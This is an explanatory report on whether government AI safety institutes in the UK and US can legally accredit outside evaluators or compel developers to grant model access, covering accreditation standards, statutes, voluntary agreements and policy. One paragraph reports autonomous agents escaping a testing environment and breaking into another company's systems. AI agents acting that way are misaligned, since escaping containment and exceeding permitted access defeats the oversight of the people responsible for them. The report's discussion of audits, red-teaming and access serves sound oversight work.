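# The legal authority of government AI safety institutes to accredit outside evaluators

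## Accreditation, vetting and compelled access: the three powers at issue

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. The two best known are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards. CAISI was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in autumn 2026. An international network links ten of these bodies. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) counts three joint testing exercises that the network has published. UK AISI and CAISI rely mainly on voluntary agreements with developers to examine their models.

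Outside evaluators do similar work but are independent of both developers and government. They include non-profit laboratories, university groups and commercial auditors. Some try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour, known as red-teaming. Others measure its skill at dangerous tasks or check whether a developer follows its own safety procedures. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), an overview by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital-rights group, gives the usual case for them, which is that outsiders may have fewer conflicts of interest than a developer's own staff and that they bring other kinds of expertise.

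People who want an institute to "approve" outside evaluators may have any of three legal powers in mind. Vetting means checking a firm's competence, independence and security before anyone trusts it with a task or a model. Accreditation is the formal version, in which an authorised body recognises that a firm is competent to carry out specified tests or audits. Licensing goes further, because a firm without a licence either may not do the work at all or does work that does not count towards a developer's legal duties. Compelled access is a power over the developer, who must hand over a model or information or face a penalty.

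### What each power would change

Suppose that Calder, a fictional firm of fifteen people, tests whether language models give real help to someone planning a cyberattack, and that Vantry, a fictional developer, is about to release a new model. With none of the three powers in force, Calder can ask Vantry for access. Vantry may refuse, or may offer two weeks of access to the model's replies under a confidentiality agreement. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes the typical terms as limited access to the model, limited technical information and limited time. If Calder tests the model without Vantry's permission, it risks losing its account or receiving a legal threat, a problem that Adan and colleagues find in earlier research on auditors.

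Even after a security incident, a company may consent to only a very narrow investigation. In 2026 autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, describe the terms of what they call the only external investigation. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

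An institute that vets Calder checks whether it can run its tests and repeat them, whether it takes money from the developers it assesses, and whether its computers are secure enough to hold a developer's confidential information. If Calder passes, it gets a place on a list or, if the process is formal, accreditation for a named scope, such as cyberattack tests on language models. Vetting also benefits Vantry, because a firm that has passed a security check poses a smaller risk of leaks. Developers resist outside access partly because confidential information may leak, and the fear has some basis. Goyal and colleagues cite work in which people used ordinary query access to imitate a model or extract its training data.

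Vantry still has no obligation to give Calder access, because the accreditation is the accreditor's statement about Calder and Vantry is not a party to it. A surveyor's professional qualification does not entitle her to enter a house whose owner hasn't asked for a survey. Accreditation may change Vantry's mind if it refused because it feared a leak, but if it feared the finding, accreditation would probably make it more reluctant, since people would be more likely to believe the finding.

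Official standing and hands on the model come apart even among the institutes. In a joint exercise on AI agents in 2025, Kenya's institute built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the UK led the testing, and Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya ran a model. (They add, fairly, that this does not settle whether Kenya could have repeated the evaluation alone.)

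Licensing would alter Calder's position far more. In the strict form, testing advanced models for hire without a licence is unlawful, so an institute that withdraws Calder's licence closes that business. In the milder form, Calder may test any model it can access, but only a licensed firm's audit satisfies Vantry's legal duty to have one. Without that duty, a milder licence is worth little more than an accreditation. Vantry must at most hire a licensed firm, so it can pass over Calder for a more lenient competitor. Strict licensing could even reduce scrutiny if it shut out the academics and amateurs who now find faults without pay.

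Only compelled access applies directly to Vantry. Vantry would have to open its model, or specified records, to the institute or a firm the institute names, and would face a penalty for refusing. Such a law could work without an accreditation scheme, though a legislature would be reckless to send unvetted people into a developer's systems. That is a good reason to put the two powers in one bill, and probably one reason people confuse them.

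The usefulness of compelled access depends on how the statute defines it. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how far the auditor could see into the audited model, how many queries it could make, and how large its own network was. For measuring whether a classifier treats two groups differently, the number of queries and the size of the auditor's network mattered more than access to the model's internals. For catching a developer who presents the answer to one question as the answer to another, internal access was decisive. For detecting lies by four large language models, access to the first level of the model's internal layers gave most of the benefit. The first two tasks used small classifiers that the researchers had built themselves, so the exact trade-offs may not carry over to a frontier model, but it seems safe to say that different audits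 need different kinds of access. A statute that orders "access" without specifying the kind could leave Calder with only the model's replies, which would be enough for some audits but ruin others. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI already has this gap, because it expects "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without settling what that means.

### The chain from accreditor to product

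The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) maintain the vocabulary of accreditation. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a NIST primer, explains how the terms fit together. Testing determines some characteristic of a thing by a set procedure, but a test report alone is not a statement that the thing meets a requirement. An audit is a systematic, independent and documented examination of records and other evidence to establish how far someone meets stated requirements. Certification, which may follow, is a third party's declaration that a product, process, system or person meets the requirements. When a manufacturer makes that declaration about its own product, it is called a supplier's declaration of conformity.

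Accreditation is a third party's statement about the testers, auditors or certifiers themselves. The definition in the 2018 primer covers only competence. The 2020 edition of the ISO/IEC vocabulary, which Gaia-X's *Accreditation* reproduces for a European data-infrastructure project, adds impartiality and consistent operation. This addition matters for evaluators who may depend on developers for money and access.

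Each kind of body in the chain has a standard of its own.

| Who acts | Standard for that body | What it might do in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditor | ISO/IEC 17011 | Examines Calder's staff, methods and records, and accredits it for a named scope |
| Testing laboratory | ISO/IEC 17025 | Measures how often Vantry's model completes a hacking task |
| Inspection body | ISO/IEC 17020 | Examines the safeguards around the model and judges whether they meet the requirements |
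| Certifier | ISO/IEC 17065 (products), ISO/IEC 17021-1 (management systems) | Declares that Vantry's model or safety procedures meet a published standard |

Accreditors have their own standard, ISO/IEC 17011, which sets requirements for their competence, consistency and impartiality and which ISO (2017) confirmed as current in 2023. ANAB's *ISO/IEC 17011*, a page from a US accreditation body, lists testing, calibration, inspection, several kinds of certification, validation and verification among the activities that accreditors can cover. Accreditors declare their own compliance with the standard, and Carnahan and Phelps describe peer assessment, in which staff from similar bodies examine one another, as a further source of confidence. Neither self-declaration nor peer assessment involves a legislature. Britain and the United States both have national accreditation systems that work this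 way.

Accreditation needs a legislature or regulator behind it to have legal consequences. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires products used in workplaces to meet safety standards, and it recognises private laboratories to assess them. The laboratories must comply with ISO/IEC 17025 and 17065 and with OSHA's own additional policies, and OSHA audits them afterwards. OSHA regulates employers, so its rule reaches manufacturers indirectly, through customers who need approved equipment. The Federal Communications Commission instead requires manufacturers to have radio transmitters certified by a private body that the commission has approved. Energy Star, the US efficiency label, is voluntary, but manufacturers want the label enough to submit to independent certification. An AI accreditation scheme with no law behind it would need to offer something that developers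 want as much.

The chain also depends on requirements that the product must meet, and AI has few of them. The Center for Democracy and Technology calls the design of evaluations that reliably measure their target notoriously difficult, and notes that experts disagree about the main risks. An accreditor could confirm that Calder runs its hacking test carefully and gets repeatable results, but would have much less basis for judging whether a low score means that the model is safe. For now, inspection may suit AI better than laboratory testing, because the definition of inspection allows professional judgement against general requirements. Carnahan and Phelps note that this flexibility makes the result more subjective.

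### Where a public body gets its powers

In *FEC v. Cruz* (2022), the U.S. Supreme Court repeated that a federal agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress authorizes it by statute. The phrase comes from a 1986 telephone case, *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC*, in which the Court held that the Federal Communications Commission could not impose its depreciation methods on state regulators merely because it thought this would best serve federal policy. Similarly, even a strong argument for testing AI models before release would not by itself let CAISI order a developer to submit one.

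Whether a federal agency needs express statutory authority depends on the action, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Can Agencies Take Actions That They Are Not Expressly Authorized by Statute* (2016). An agency generally needs express authority to lease out federal property, because the Constitution leaves the disposal of that property to Congress, but it can grant revocable permission to use the same property without such authority. It also needs express authority to commit funds that Congress has not yet appropriated, but generally not to sign an ordinary contract for goods or services that it will use itself.

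CAISI could presumably hire Calder to run tests and check its competence beforehand. It might also be able to keep a voluntary list of evaluators as part of its general mission. *Conformity Assessment Considerations for Federal Agencies* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018) describes assessment programmes that serve an agency's mission, as well as ones that serve a regulation or a purchase. Congress would have to authorise a fine for Vantry or a ban on Calder's trading without a licence.

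British ministers have more latitude because they can draw on Acts of Parliament, on the royal prerogative (the Crown's surviving historic powers) and on the common law, which lets the Crown make contracts, employ staff and convey land as a person could. The House of Lords Constitution Committee's *The pre-emption of Parliament*, published in 2013, examines how far the common-law powers go. It starts from a 1945 memorandum in which Sir Granville Ram, then the government's chief legislative drafter, advised that a minister may do anything the Crown may do unless a statute forbids it. The committee concluded that this no longer describes the law accurately, because ministers are now also restricted by judicial review, human rights law, the existing rights and significant interests of private persons, and the rules on public spending.

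One case in the committee's report comes close to a vetting scheme. The Secretary of State for Health kept a list of people unsuitable to work with children, although no Act expressly allowed it. In *ex parte C* (2000) the Court of Appeal found the list lawful, reasoning that a private person could have kept one and that keeping it did not in itself interfere with anyone's rights. By the same reasoning, UK AISI can presumably keep a list of evaluators it considers fit. That authority is not entirely secure. In a 2008 case on local government reorganisation, Lord Justice Carnwath accepted that *ex parte C* bound the court but expressed some sympathy for a return to statute and prerogative as the only sources of power. A colleague on the same bench distanced himself from those remarks. An evaluator that UK AISI left off its list could ask a court to review the decision as irrational or unfair.

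A UK department cannot impose duties or penalties on others without an Act. It can attach conditions to a scheme that firms join by choice, but it cannot order Vantry to open its model, fine Vantry for refusing, or make unlicensed testing an offence. Putting UK AISI on a statutory footing, with an Act setting out its existence, duties and powers, could provide all of these powers, though it might make the institute less flexible. Ram contrasted ministers with statutory corporations, which have only the powers that their statutes give them. If Parliament made UK AISI a separate corporation, its lawyers would therefore have to find a basis in the Act for each of its activities.

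### What a contract can supply

Without a statute, an institute can negotiate with developers. Vantry could promise an institute early access to each new model for a fixed period, agree that Calder may join the tests, and accept publication of the results. If the promise is legally binding and Vantry breaks it, the institute can sue. A government can also refuse to buy any model that an accredited evaluator has not tested. This might persuade a developer that wants public contracts, but it would not influence one that sells elsewhere.

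A contract binds only the parties who sign it, so it gives an institute no hold over a developer who declines, and that developer may be the one whose model most needs testing. A contract also cannot make refusal an offence or stop an unlicensed rival of Calder's from selling audits to Vantry. Because contracts expire, an institute that needs Vantry to sign again next year has a reason to go easy on it this year. Adan and colleagues, drawing on work by Meredith Whittaker, describe the same pressure on researchers who depend on companies' infrastructure and so have a reason to avoid findings that might lose them their access.

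## 2023 to 2025: institutes created without a statute

In the first week of November 2023, during the international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the British and American governments each announced an AI safety institute without asking their legislatures for a law. A minister can create an office inside a department in days, whereas an Act usually takes months. Without a statute, each institute started with only the powers its parent body already had.

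### Britain: a command paper

The British institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government research team that the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary announced in April 2023. In November, Michelle Donelan, then Technology Secretary, presented the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) to Parliament as a command paper, a policy document that a minister lays before Parliament in the Crown's name. MPs may debate a command paper, but they do not enact it, and it imposes no duty on anyone outside government. The paper created the institute by stating that, from that day, the Taskforce would become the AI Safety Institute.

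The paper cites no Act as its authority, and it hardly needed one, given the Crown's common-law power to employ staff and make contracts.

The institute's three functions were to evaluate advanced AI systems, carry out basic safety research, and pass information "on a voluntary basis" between companies, governments, academics and the public. The department chose four subjects for the institute's early evaluations: capabilities that could help criminals or weapons-makers, effects on society such as bias and manipulation, the strength of a system's safeguards, and the risk that people lose control of a system.

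Donelan's department also said that the institute is not a regulator and does not decide what the government regulates. The institute does not declare any system safe or take responsibility for a developer's decision to release one. In the paper's definitions, an evaluation is not a pass/fail test and sets no conditions for deployment.

The paper presents outside evaluators as partners. The department observed that only a few private organisations were evaluating the most advanced models, that most of this work took place inside the leading companies, and that neither governments nor other outsiders could verify the results. It chose to have the government run its own tests, alone or with external organisations, rather than create a scheme for vetting evaluators and getting them access. It also promised that the institute would support existing evaluation companies and not compete with them.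 The paper comes closest to accreditation when it describes a role for government in "greater standardisation" of evaluation and in promoting good practice.

In one passage, however, the department argued that only governments can evaluate some national security risks, because the work requires very sensitive knowledge. On that view, an institute could not give some tests to even a competent outside firm unless the firm's staff had clearance to see the material.

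The institute could still have kept an informal list of evaluators it trusted, but the paper did not assign it that task.

### The United States: an executive order and a press release

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe, secure and trustworthy development of AI, on 30 October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023). An executive order can direct federal agencies to use powers that Congress has given them, but it cannot create new ones. Section 4.1 required the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the director of NIST, to produce within 270 days guidelines for developing AI safely, guidance and benchmarks for evaluating and auditing dangerous capabilities, and procedures for developers to red-team their models. It also required NIST to help make testing environments available.

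Section 4.2 went further, because Biden based it on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that gives the President powers over industry for national defence. Within 90 days, the Secretary of Commerce had to require reports from any company developing, or showing an intention to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", the order's term for a powerful general model that could threaten national security. Until the Secretary set other thresholds, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total power.

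The reporting duty came closer to compelled access than anything else in these two sections, but it did not require companies to hand over their models. Companies had to report their training plans, their security measures, who held the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the results of red-team tests. They could run the tests themselves, and NIST wrote the guidance for them to follow. The reports went to the federal government at large, and neither section mentions a safety institute. The sections mention third-party evaluators once, in a list of groups that the Secretary of Energy was to consult, as appropriate, while building that department's own evaluation tools.

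The U.S. Department of Commerce announced the institute in a press release, *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), in the same week as the order. The department said it would set up the institute through NIST, at the President's direction, to support the responsibilities he had just assigned. The planned work closely matched section 4.1. The institute would help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models, write standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and provide test environments for researchers. It would draw on partners in industry, universities and civil society, and cooperate with its British counterpart. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo later appointed Elizabeth Kelly as its first director, and the department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership* again states that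 the institute was set up at Biden's direction.

Congress included $10 million to set up the institute in its fiscal 2024 appropriations law, according to *NIST Launches AI Safety Institute*, an article from the Insights Association, a trade body for market researchers. The funding is some evidence that Congress approved of the office, but it gave the office no authority over any developer.

### The statutes that NIST already had

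On 2 November 2023, NIST published *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium*, a notice inviting companies, universities and non-profits to join a research consortium. Its last line is the clearest guide to the law behind the American institute. There, NIST cited three sources of authority for the invitation: the functions in its founding statute, the AI section that Congress added in 2021, and the law on cooperative research between federal laboratories and outsiders.

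NIST's founding statute dates from 1901. Its current text, *Establishment, functions, and activities* (2024) in the U.S. Code, establishes a "science, engineering, technology, and measurement laboratory" inside the Commerce Department and gives it functions that suit a laboratory, such as assisting industry, developing measurements, cooperating with others on voluntary standards, and advising. Several functions easily cover AI testing. NIST may develop methods for testing "systems", study computer systems, publish data, and sign contracts on terms it thinks appropriate. Its power to certify, however, covers measuring standards, measuring apparatus, and reference materials. NIST also coordinates public bodies' testing and certification with the private sector's to remove duplication, which presupposes that someone else imposes the requirements.

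A closing item lets NIST undertake "similar" activities that its director considers appropriate. A determined lawyer might rest a register of AI evaluators on that item, or on the power to advise government and industry about technical problems. It would be very hard to rest a fine on it, since nothing else in the list involves a penalty. (NIST does already accredit laboratories through a voluntary programme, and whether that could take in AI evaluators depends on the programme's own rules.)

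NIST helps industry write voluntary standards for protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattack. The statute bars federal, state, tribal and local agencies from using information that companies voluntarily share for that purpose to regulate anyone. It also bars NIST from requiring specific products or designs in this work. The statute's AI section has no similar ban on regulatory use, so a developer that gives CAISI a model and worries that the results may be used to regulate it must look for protection in the agreement it signs.

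Congress wrote the AI section, 15 U.S.C. 278h-1, into a defence bill that became law on 1 January 2021. The current text requires NIST to advance "collaborative frameworks, standards, guidelines" for AI and to support technical standards for trustworthy systems. It also permits the director to support research, best practices and voluntary standards on topics including the safety and robustness of AI systems and "auditing mechanisms and benchmarks". The last phrase comes closest to covering outside evaluators, but it authorises work on how to conduct audits without specifying who may conduct them.

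The same section requires NIST to develop a framework for managing AI risks, which must be voluntary and must not require anyone to use a particular product or service. In 2022 Congress also allowed NIST to set up testbeds to examine how AI systems fail, malfunction or succumb to attack, which is much of what CAISI does today. The section does not oblige anyone to supply a model for testing. Nor does it mention a safety institute; the "institutes" it refers to are the national AI research institutes, a separate programme of research centres. The section's spending figures rise from $64 million in fiscal 2021 to $93.7 million in fiscal 2025 and stop there, although NIST's duties have no end date.

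The remaining provision, 15 U.S.C. 3710a, allows an agency to let the director of a federal laboratory sign a cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, with a company, a university, a non-profit or almost any other person. Each side can contribute staff, facilities, equipment or intellectual property, but only the partner can contribute money. The contributions must go toward specified research or development that is consistent with the laboratory's mission, which suits joint testing of a model well. Vantry, the fictional developer from earlier, would provide its model, CAISI would provide testers, and the two would agree on the tests.

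Confidentiality is probably much of a CRADA's appeal to a developer. The government cannot disclose trade secrets or confidential commercial information that it obtains from a CRADA partner. If the joint research itself produces such information, the laboratory may protect it for up to five years, even against requests under the Freedom of Information Act.

The same protection limits what CAISI could do for Calder, the fictional testing firm. CAISI can sign a CRADA with Calder too, but it cannot share Vantry's secrets with Calder unless Vantry agrees. An evaluator seeking access to a developer's model through the institute therefore needs the same consent as one who asks the developer directly, though the developer may give it more readily when a government laboratory is involved.

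Under a CRADA, the laboratory may also accept money and staff from its partner and use the money to hire people for the project. Congress saw a danger in such close ties and told agencies to review their conduct standards for conflicts of interest. Even so, an institute that took a developer's money for a testing project would be in an awkward position if it then judged whether Calder was too dependent on the same developer.

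The consortium illustrates how little vetting these agreements involve. NIST opened it to all organisations that could contribute expertise, data, products or models, and accepted complete letters of interest on a first-come, first-served basis. Applicants had to name their role, their expertise and the tools they would bring. NIST's notice did not require evidence that an applicant's tests gave repeatable results, that its computers were secure or that it was independent of developers. Calder could have joined by filling in a web form and signing a CRADA, and Vantry could have learned almost nothing about Calder's competence from its membership. When NIST relaunched the consortium in May 2026, it kept the first-come rule for new members and required existing members to sign an amendment accepting the changes (NIST, 2026).

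None of the three provisions lets NIST enter a company's premises, order it to hand over a model, fine it for refusing, or bar unapproved firms from testing. They also don't make a developer's legal duties depend on NIST's opinion of an evaluator. CAISI can offer developers only expertise, discretion and a government contact, and they may decline all of it.

### The Bletchley pledge and the MPs' report

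In Britain the institute had even less legal basis, and its access depended on the developers' promises. Earlier in 2023 the Prime Minister had announced that leading AI companies would give the Taskforce "priority access" to their systems. The command paper implied that the government had not yet secured the same access for the institute, the Taskforce's successor. It said ministers would "seek" that access so that the institute's staff could carry out "unhindered" evaluations. At the Bletchley summit the government and the developers then reached some understanding that the institute would test new models before release.

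Descriptions of that understanding vary. Greg Clark, the Conservative MP who chaired the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called it an agreement that developers would submit new models to the institute. The passages of his committee's report quoted in Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs* refer more cautiously to a "reported agreement", and the article adds that it was voluntary. None of these accounts gives a deadline, defines a new model or mentions a consequence for withholding one.

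In 2024 Politico reported that the institute had failed to get access to some developers' models before release. Without an agreed text, outsiders could not tell whether a company had broken its promise or had never promised what ministers thought. A developer that gave the institute a model a day before launch, or showed it the model's replies but not its internal workings, could have claimed to be keeping its promise. The word "unhindered" in the command paper would not have helped the government in a dispute, because it described what ministers hoped to get.

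The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee took up the reports in May 2024, in its last report before the general election. If the reports were true, the MPs wrote, the lack of access would undermine the institute's mission and its ability to increase public trust in AI. They wanted the government to state which models the institute had tested before release, how it had tested them, what it had found, and whether any developer had refused to make a change it requested. *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, the committee's press statement on the report, also calls on the next government to name any developer that had refused access and to publish that developer's justification. Computer Weekly asked the department whether it had tested all the models that the companies had agreed to provide, and got no response.

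Naming companies was a sensible remedy for MPs to propose under the existing law, since a minister needs no Act to publish a company's name. It works only on companies that mind the publicity, and it would embarrass firms whose goodwill the institute needs for access to their next models. It would at least have shown who was taking part, which the voluntary arrangement had left unclear. The committee also wanted the next government to be ready to legislate, but the press statement mentions this only for gaps in existing regulators' powers, and does not mention a power for the institute to compel access.

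In the same month, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a follow-up summit in Seoul. They agreed to assess their models' risks throughout development and use, to set thresholds for unacceptable risk, and not to develop or deploy a system whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate. These commitments were also voluntary and, in Computer Weekly's summary, cover what the companies do themselves, so they did little to settle who else may examine the models. Yoshua Bengio, who was leading the international scientific report commissioned at the Bletchley summit, welcomed the commitments and said other regulatory measures would have to accompany them.

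### The American memoranda

On 29 August 2024 the American institute announced separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each memorandum sets up a framework for the institute to receive access to the company's major new models before and after public release. The institute and the companies would also do joint research on how to evaluate capabilities and risks and how to reduce those risks. The institute planned to work closely with UK AISI to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

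NIST did not state in the announcement how long before release a company must provide a model, who decides whether a model counts as "major", or how much of the model the testers may see. It also did not state how long the arrangement lasts or who may end it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the memoranda as not legally binding. If that is right, either side can presumably withdraw at any time, and the institute could not sue a company for releasing a model without showing it to the institute first.

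It is also unclear whether the institute may bring in outside evaluators. The announcement gives only one other organisation, UK AISI, a part in the work. UK AISI is a government body with its own links to the developers, so its involvement is a weak precedent for a private firm like Calder. Nothing in NIST's statutes would prevent a developer from agreeing to let Calder join a particular test, and the institute could propose it. But the institute has no evident way to insist, and it would need the developer's permission to share the developer's confidential information.

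On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes as covering evaluation before release and other research. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026), an entry in a database of technology policy, adds that the government may also assess models after release and that developers may supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Such versions, which developers can choose whether to supply, are valuable because testers can learn little about a model's ability to write malicious code if it refuses to do so.

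By then CAISI had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*, an article on the government technology news site MeriTalk. The changes required only the consent of the companies and the agency. This suggests that a change of president can alter the terms of testing even when the developers and the law stay the same. An outside evaluator whose role in the testing depended on one of those agreements would have needed both sides to still want it there.

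UK AISI depends on similar access. The AI Security Institute's website lists pre-deployment access to leading models among its resources, along with its annual budget and priority use of public computing power. It also claims "privileged access" to the companies' development approaches, which enables it to support their safety decisions. Developers control the access to their models and methods, while ministers control the budget and computing power.

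### A revoked order and two new names

President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, according to NIST's list of executive orders. According to the same list, a new order directed a review of actions taken under the old one to find any that were inconsistent with the new policy or obstructed it. The rescission ended Biden's direction to collect reports under the Defense Production Act, less than fifteen months after he issued it, along with his instructions to NIST on red-teaming and evaluation.

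The institute survived, although its announced purpose had been to support responsibilities under an order that was no longer in force. NIST's statutes still allowed the work, and the Commerce Secretary could organise his department as he chose. In June 2025 the Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center remained inside NIST. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, quotes the department's description of the center as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and collaborative research. Brad Carson, the group's president, welcomed the continuity and said lawmakers now had to make sure the center had enough resources and authority.

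In 2024, members of the U.S. Congress tried to establish the institute by statute. The Senate's *Future of AI Innovation Act* would have done so within NIST, and a House bill, the *AI Advancement and Reliability Act*, would have created a similar center there under a different name. Neither bill became law before that Congress ended in January 2025, so Lutnick was not bound by a founding statute.

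Britain had renamed its institute a few months earlier. Peter Kyle, Technology Secretary in the Labour government that took office in July 2024, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Ten days later he made a written statement to Parliament and wrote to Chi Onwurah, who by then chaired the select committee. In *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) wrote, "I am renaming our AI Safety Institute," and the decision was his alone to make. In the letter, Kyle (2025) reported that he had "instructed" the institute to take a leading role in testing open and closed models from any country, and that he had launched a team there to work with the Home Office on criminal misuse.

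Kyle presented the new name as a better description of what the staff had always done, and told Parliament that their work did not centre on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias. The founding paper only partly supports this account. It made societal impacts one of the institute's four priorities for evaluation, and listed biased outputs, systemic discrimination and effects on democracy under that heading. It also suggested that the institute might build tools to search training data for bias. Kyle's letter placed work on bias with other programmes in his department. A minister had set the institute's priorities in a command paper, and Kyle was able to change them by letter.

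That would be a weakness in an accreditor. If UK AISI had vetted Calder in 2024 to test models for discriminatory answers, by 2025 Calder would have held an approval from a body that no longer worked on the subject. Evaluators have to invest in staff, secure computers and methods well before they earn anything, and a developer who pays for an approved test wants the approval to mean the same thing next year. Judicial review would probably be little help to a firm that lost its status this way, because ministers have wide latitude to change policy.

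Still, the arrangement has some advantages. Both institutes survived a change of governing party, unlike many offices tied to one leader's agenda. Kyle could add a criminal misuse team without waiting for a bill. If Parliament had fixed the remit in 2023, it might now be a poor fit because AI capabilities have changed so much since then, and governments do not always find time to amend Acts.

NIST, by comparison, has a statutory basis that still leaves the executive considerable freedom. A Commerce Secretary cannot abolish NIST or remove its functions, because Congress set them in statute, and Trump's revocation of the Biden order left section 278h-1 untouched. But Congress told NIST to work on AI without specifying which unit should do it, what to call that unit or how much weight to give to safety, so the executive made those choices. A statute that only named an institute would protect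 the name and perhaps little else. To give an accreditation scheme any stability, a legislature would need to specify the task itself, the criteria for approving evaluators and how they can lose approval.

In July 2025 an MP asked whether the government planned to give UK AISI statutory powers. The minister's reply (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*) began with the government's view that existing regulators are best placed to oversee most AI systems, at the point where people use them. Under its founding paper, UK AISI is not a regulator.

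## 2025: whether existing accreditation law could cover AI evaluators

The MP's question in July 2025 was about new statutory powers, but evaluators can gain accreditation without them. Britain and the United States both had accreditation systems long before language models existed. In Britain, ministers appointed a company by regulation to run the system. AI evaluators can apply to it today, though UK AISI has no say in the result. In the United States, NIST accredits laboratories itself and could open a programme for AI evaluators without asking Congress, but it does not appear to have done so.

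### Britain's single accreditor

The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) is a non-profit company that the government formed in 1995 by merging several public and private bodies. *The Accreditation Regulations 2009* (2009) appoint it as the national accreditation body. Its duties come from *Regulation (EC) No 765/2008* (2008), an EU law that Great Britain kept, with amendments, after leaving the EU. (The EU's own version still applies in Northern Ireland.)

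*Regulation (EC) No 765/2008* requires the Secretary of State to appoint one accreditor for the whole country, and it applies even where both the accreditation and the testing are voluntary. It therefore already covers a firm like Calder, the fictional evaluator from earlier, which no developer has to hire. The regulation also defines accreditation as an attestation "by a national accreditation body" that an organisation is competent in a specific activity, so UK AISI's approval of Calder, however thorough, would not be accreditation in this sense.

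Ministers could not easily make UK AISI the national accreditation body instead. They may replace UKAS only if they consider that it is not performing its functions as the regulation requires, and wanting an accreditor that knows more about AI would hardly meet that test. The national body is also barred from offering the services that the organisations it accredits provide, and UK AISI tests models, as Calder does. The institute's lawyers might reply that its evaluations are not conformity assessment, which means showing whether something meets specified requirements, because they have no pass mark. That argument looks weak, since the regulation expressly lists testing among the activities of the organisations a national body accredits.

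The UK has only one accreditor, so to become one, UK AISI would have to take over everything UKAS does. Under the Department for Business and Trade's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2023) with UKAS, that includes accrediting medical laboratories, biobanks and the firms that verify greenhouse gas reports. The government would need new legislation to make UK AISI an accreditor for AI alone.

UK AISI can still vet evaluators without calling it accreditation. It can presumably keep a list of firms it trusts, by the same reasoning that let the Health Secretary keep his in *ex parte C*. Listed firms would have to advertise carefully, because an organisation that wrongly suggests it holds accreditation in the regulation's sense may be guilty of an offence under rules on misleading marketing, according to the government's accreditation guidance (last updated March 2026). Anyone who wants the word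 "accredited" in a company name needs the Secretary of State's approval.

Government policy goes further than the regulation. In the memorandum, the department agreed to recognise only UKAS accreditation for British organisations, in voluntary as well as regulated sectors. It also agreed to specify UKAS-accredited bodies wherever legislation or guidance calls for a kind of testing that accreditation covers. The memorandum is not legally binding, and either side can end it on twelve months' notice, so a minister could make an exception to this policy for AI.

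The health service already works within that rule. Anyone planning a new quality scheme in the NHS or social care must involve UKAS from an early stage. UK AISI could do something similar by writing requirements for AI evaluators and lending experts, while UKAS assessed the firms and issued the certificates. Funding need not be a legal obstacle, because the regulation makes the Secretary of State responsible for ensuring that UKAS has the resources for public-policy work that its fees don't cover. Under the memorandum, UKAS can also ask for help with the cost of starting a service that government policy requires. This division of work seems the most realistic way to give UK AISI a part in accreditation without an Act.

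### What the government chose in September 2025

On 3 September 2025 the UK government published its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, with a foreword by Feryal Clark, the minister who had answered the MP's question in July. The government uses "assurance" to mean measuring, evaluating and communicating whether AI systems are trustworthy. This covers much more than testing frontier models, including work such as checking an employer's recruitment software for bias. The government estimated that the British market had more than 524 companies and was worth about £1 billion in 2024.

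Officials were not sure how good AI assurance companies were. Some certificates in AI assurance existed, but none came from an organisation that the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) had accredited, and officials found their quality hard to judge. Companies had trouble recruiting people with the right mix of technical and legal skills, and they told researchers that clients would not give them enough information about their systems.

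To raise quality, the government chose to start by supporting professional certification or registration for individuals. It also considered certifying the processes that firms use, such as bias audits or performance tests, and encouraging accreditation of the firms themselves.

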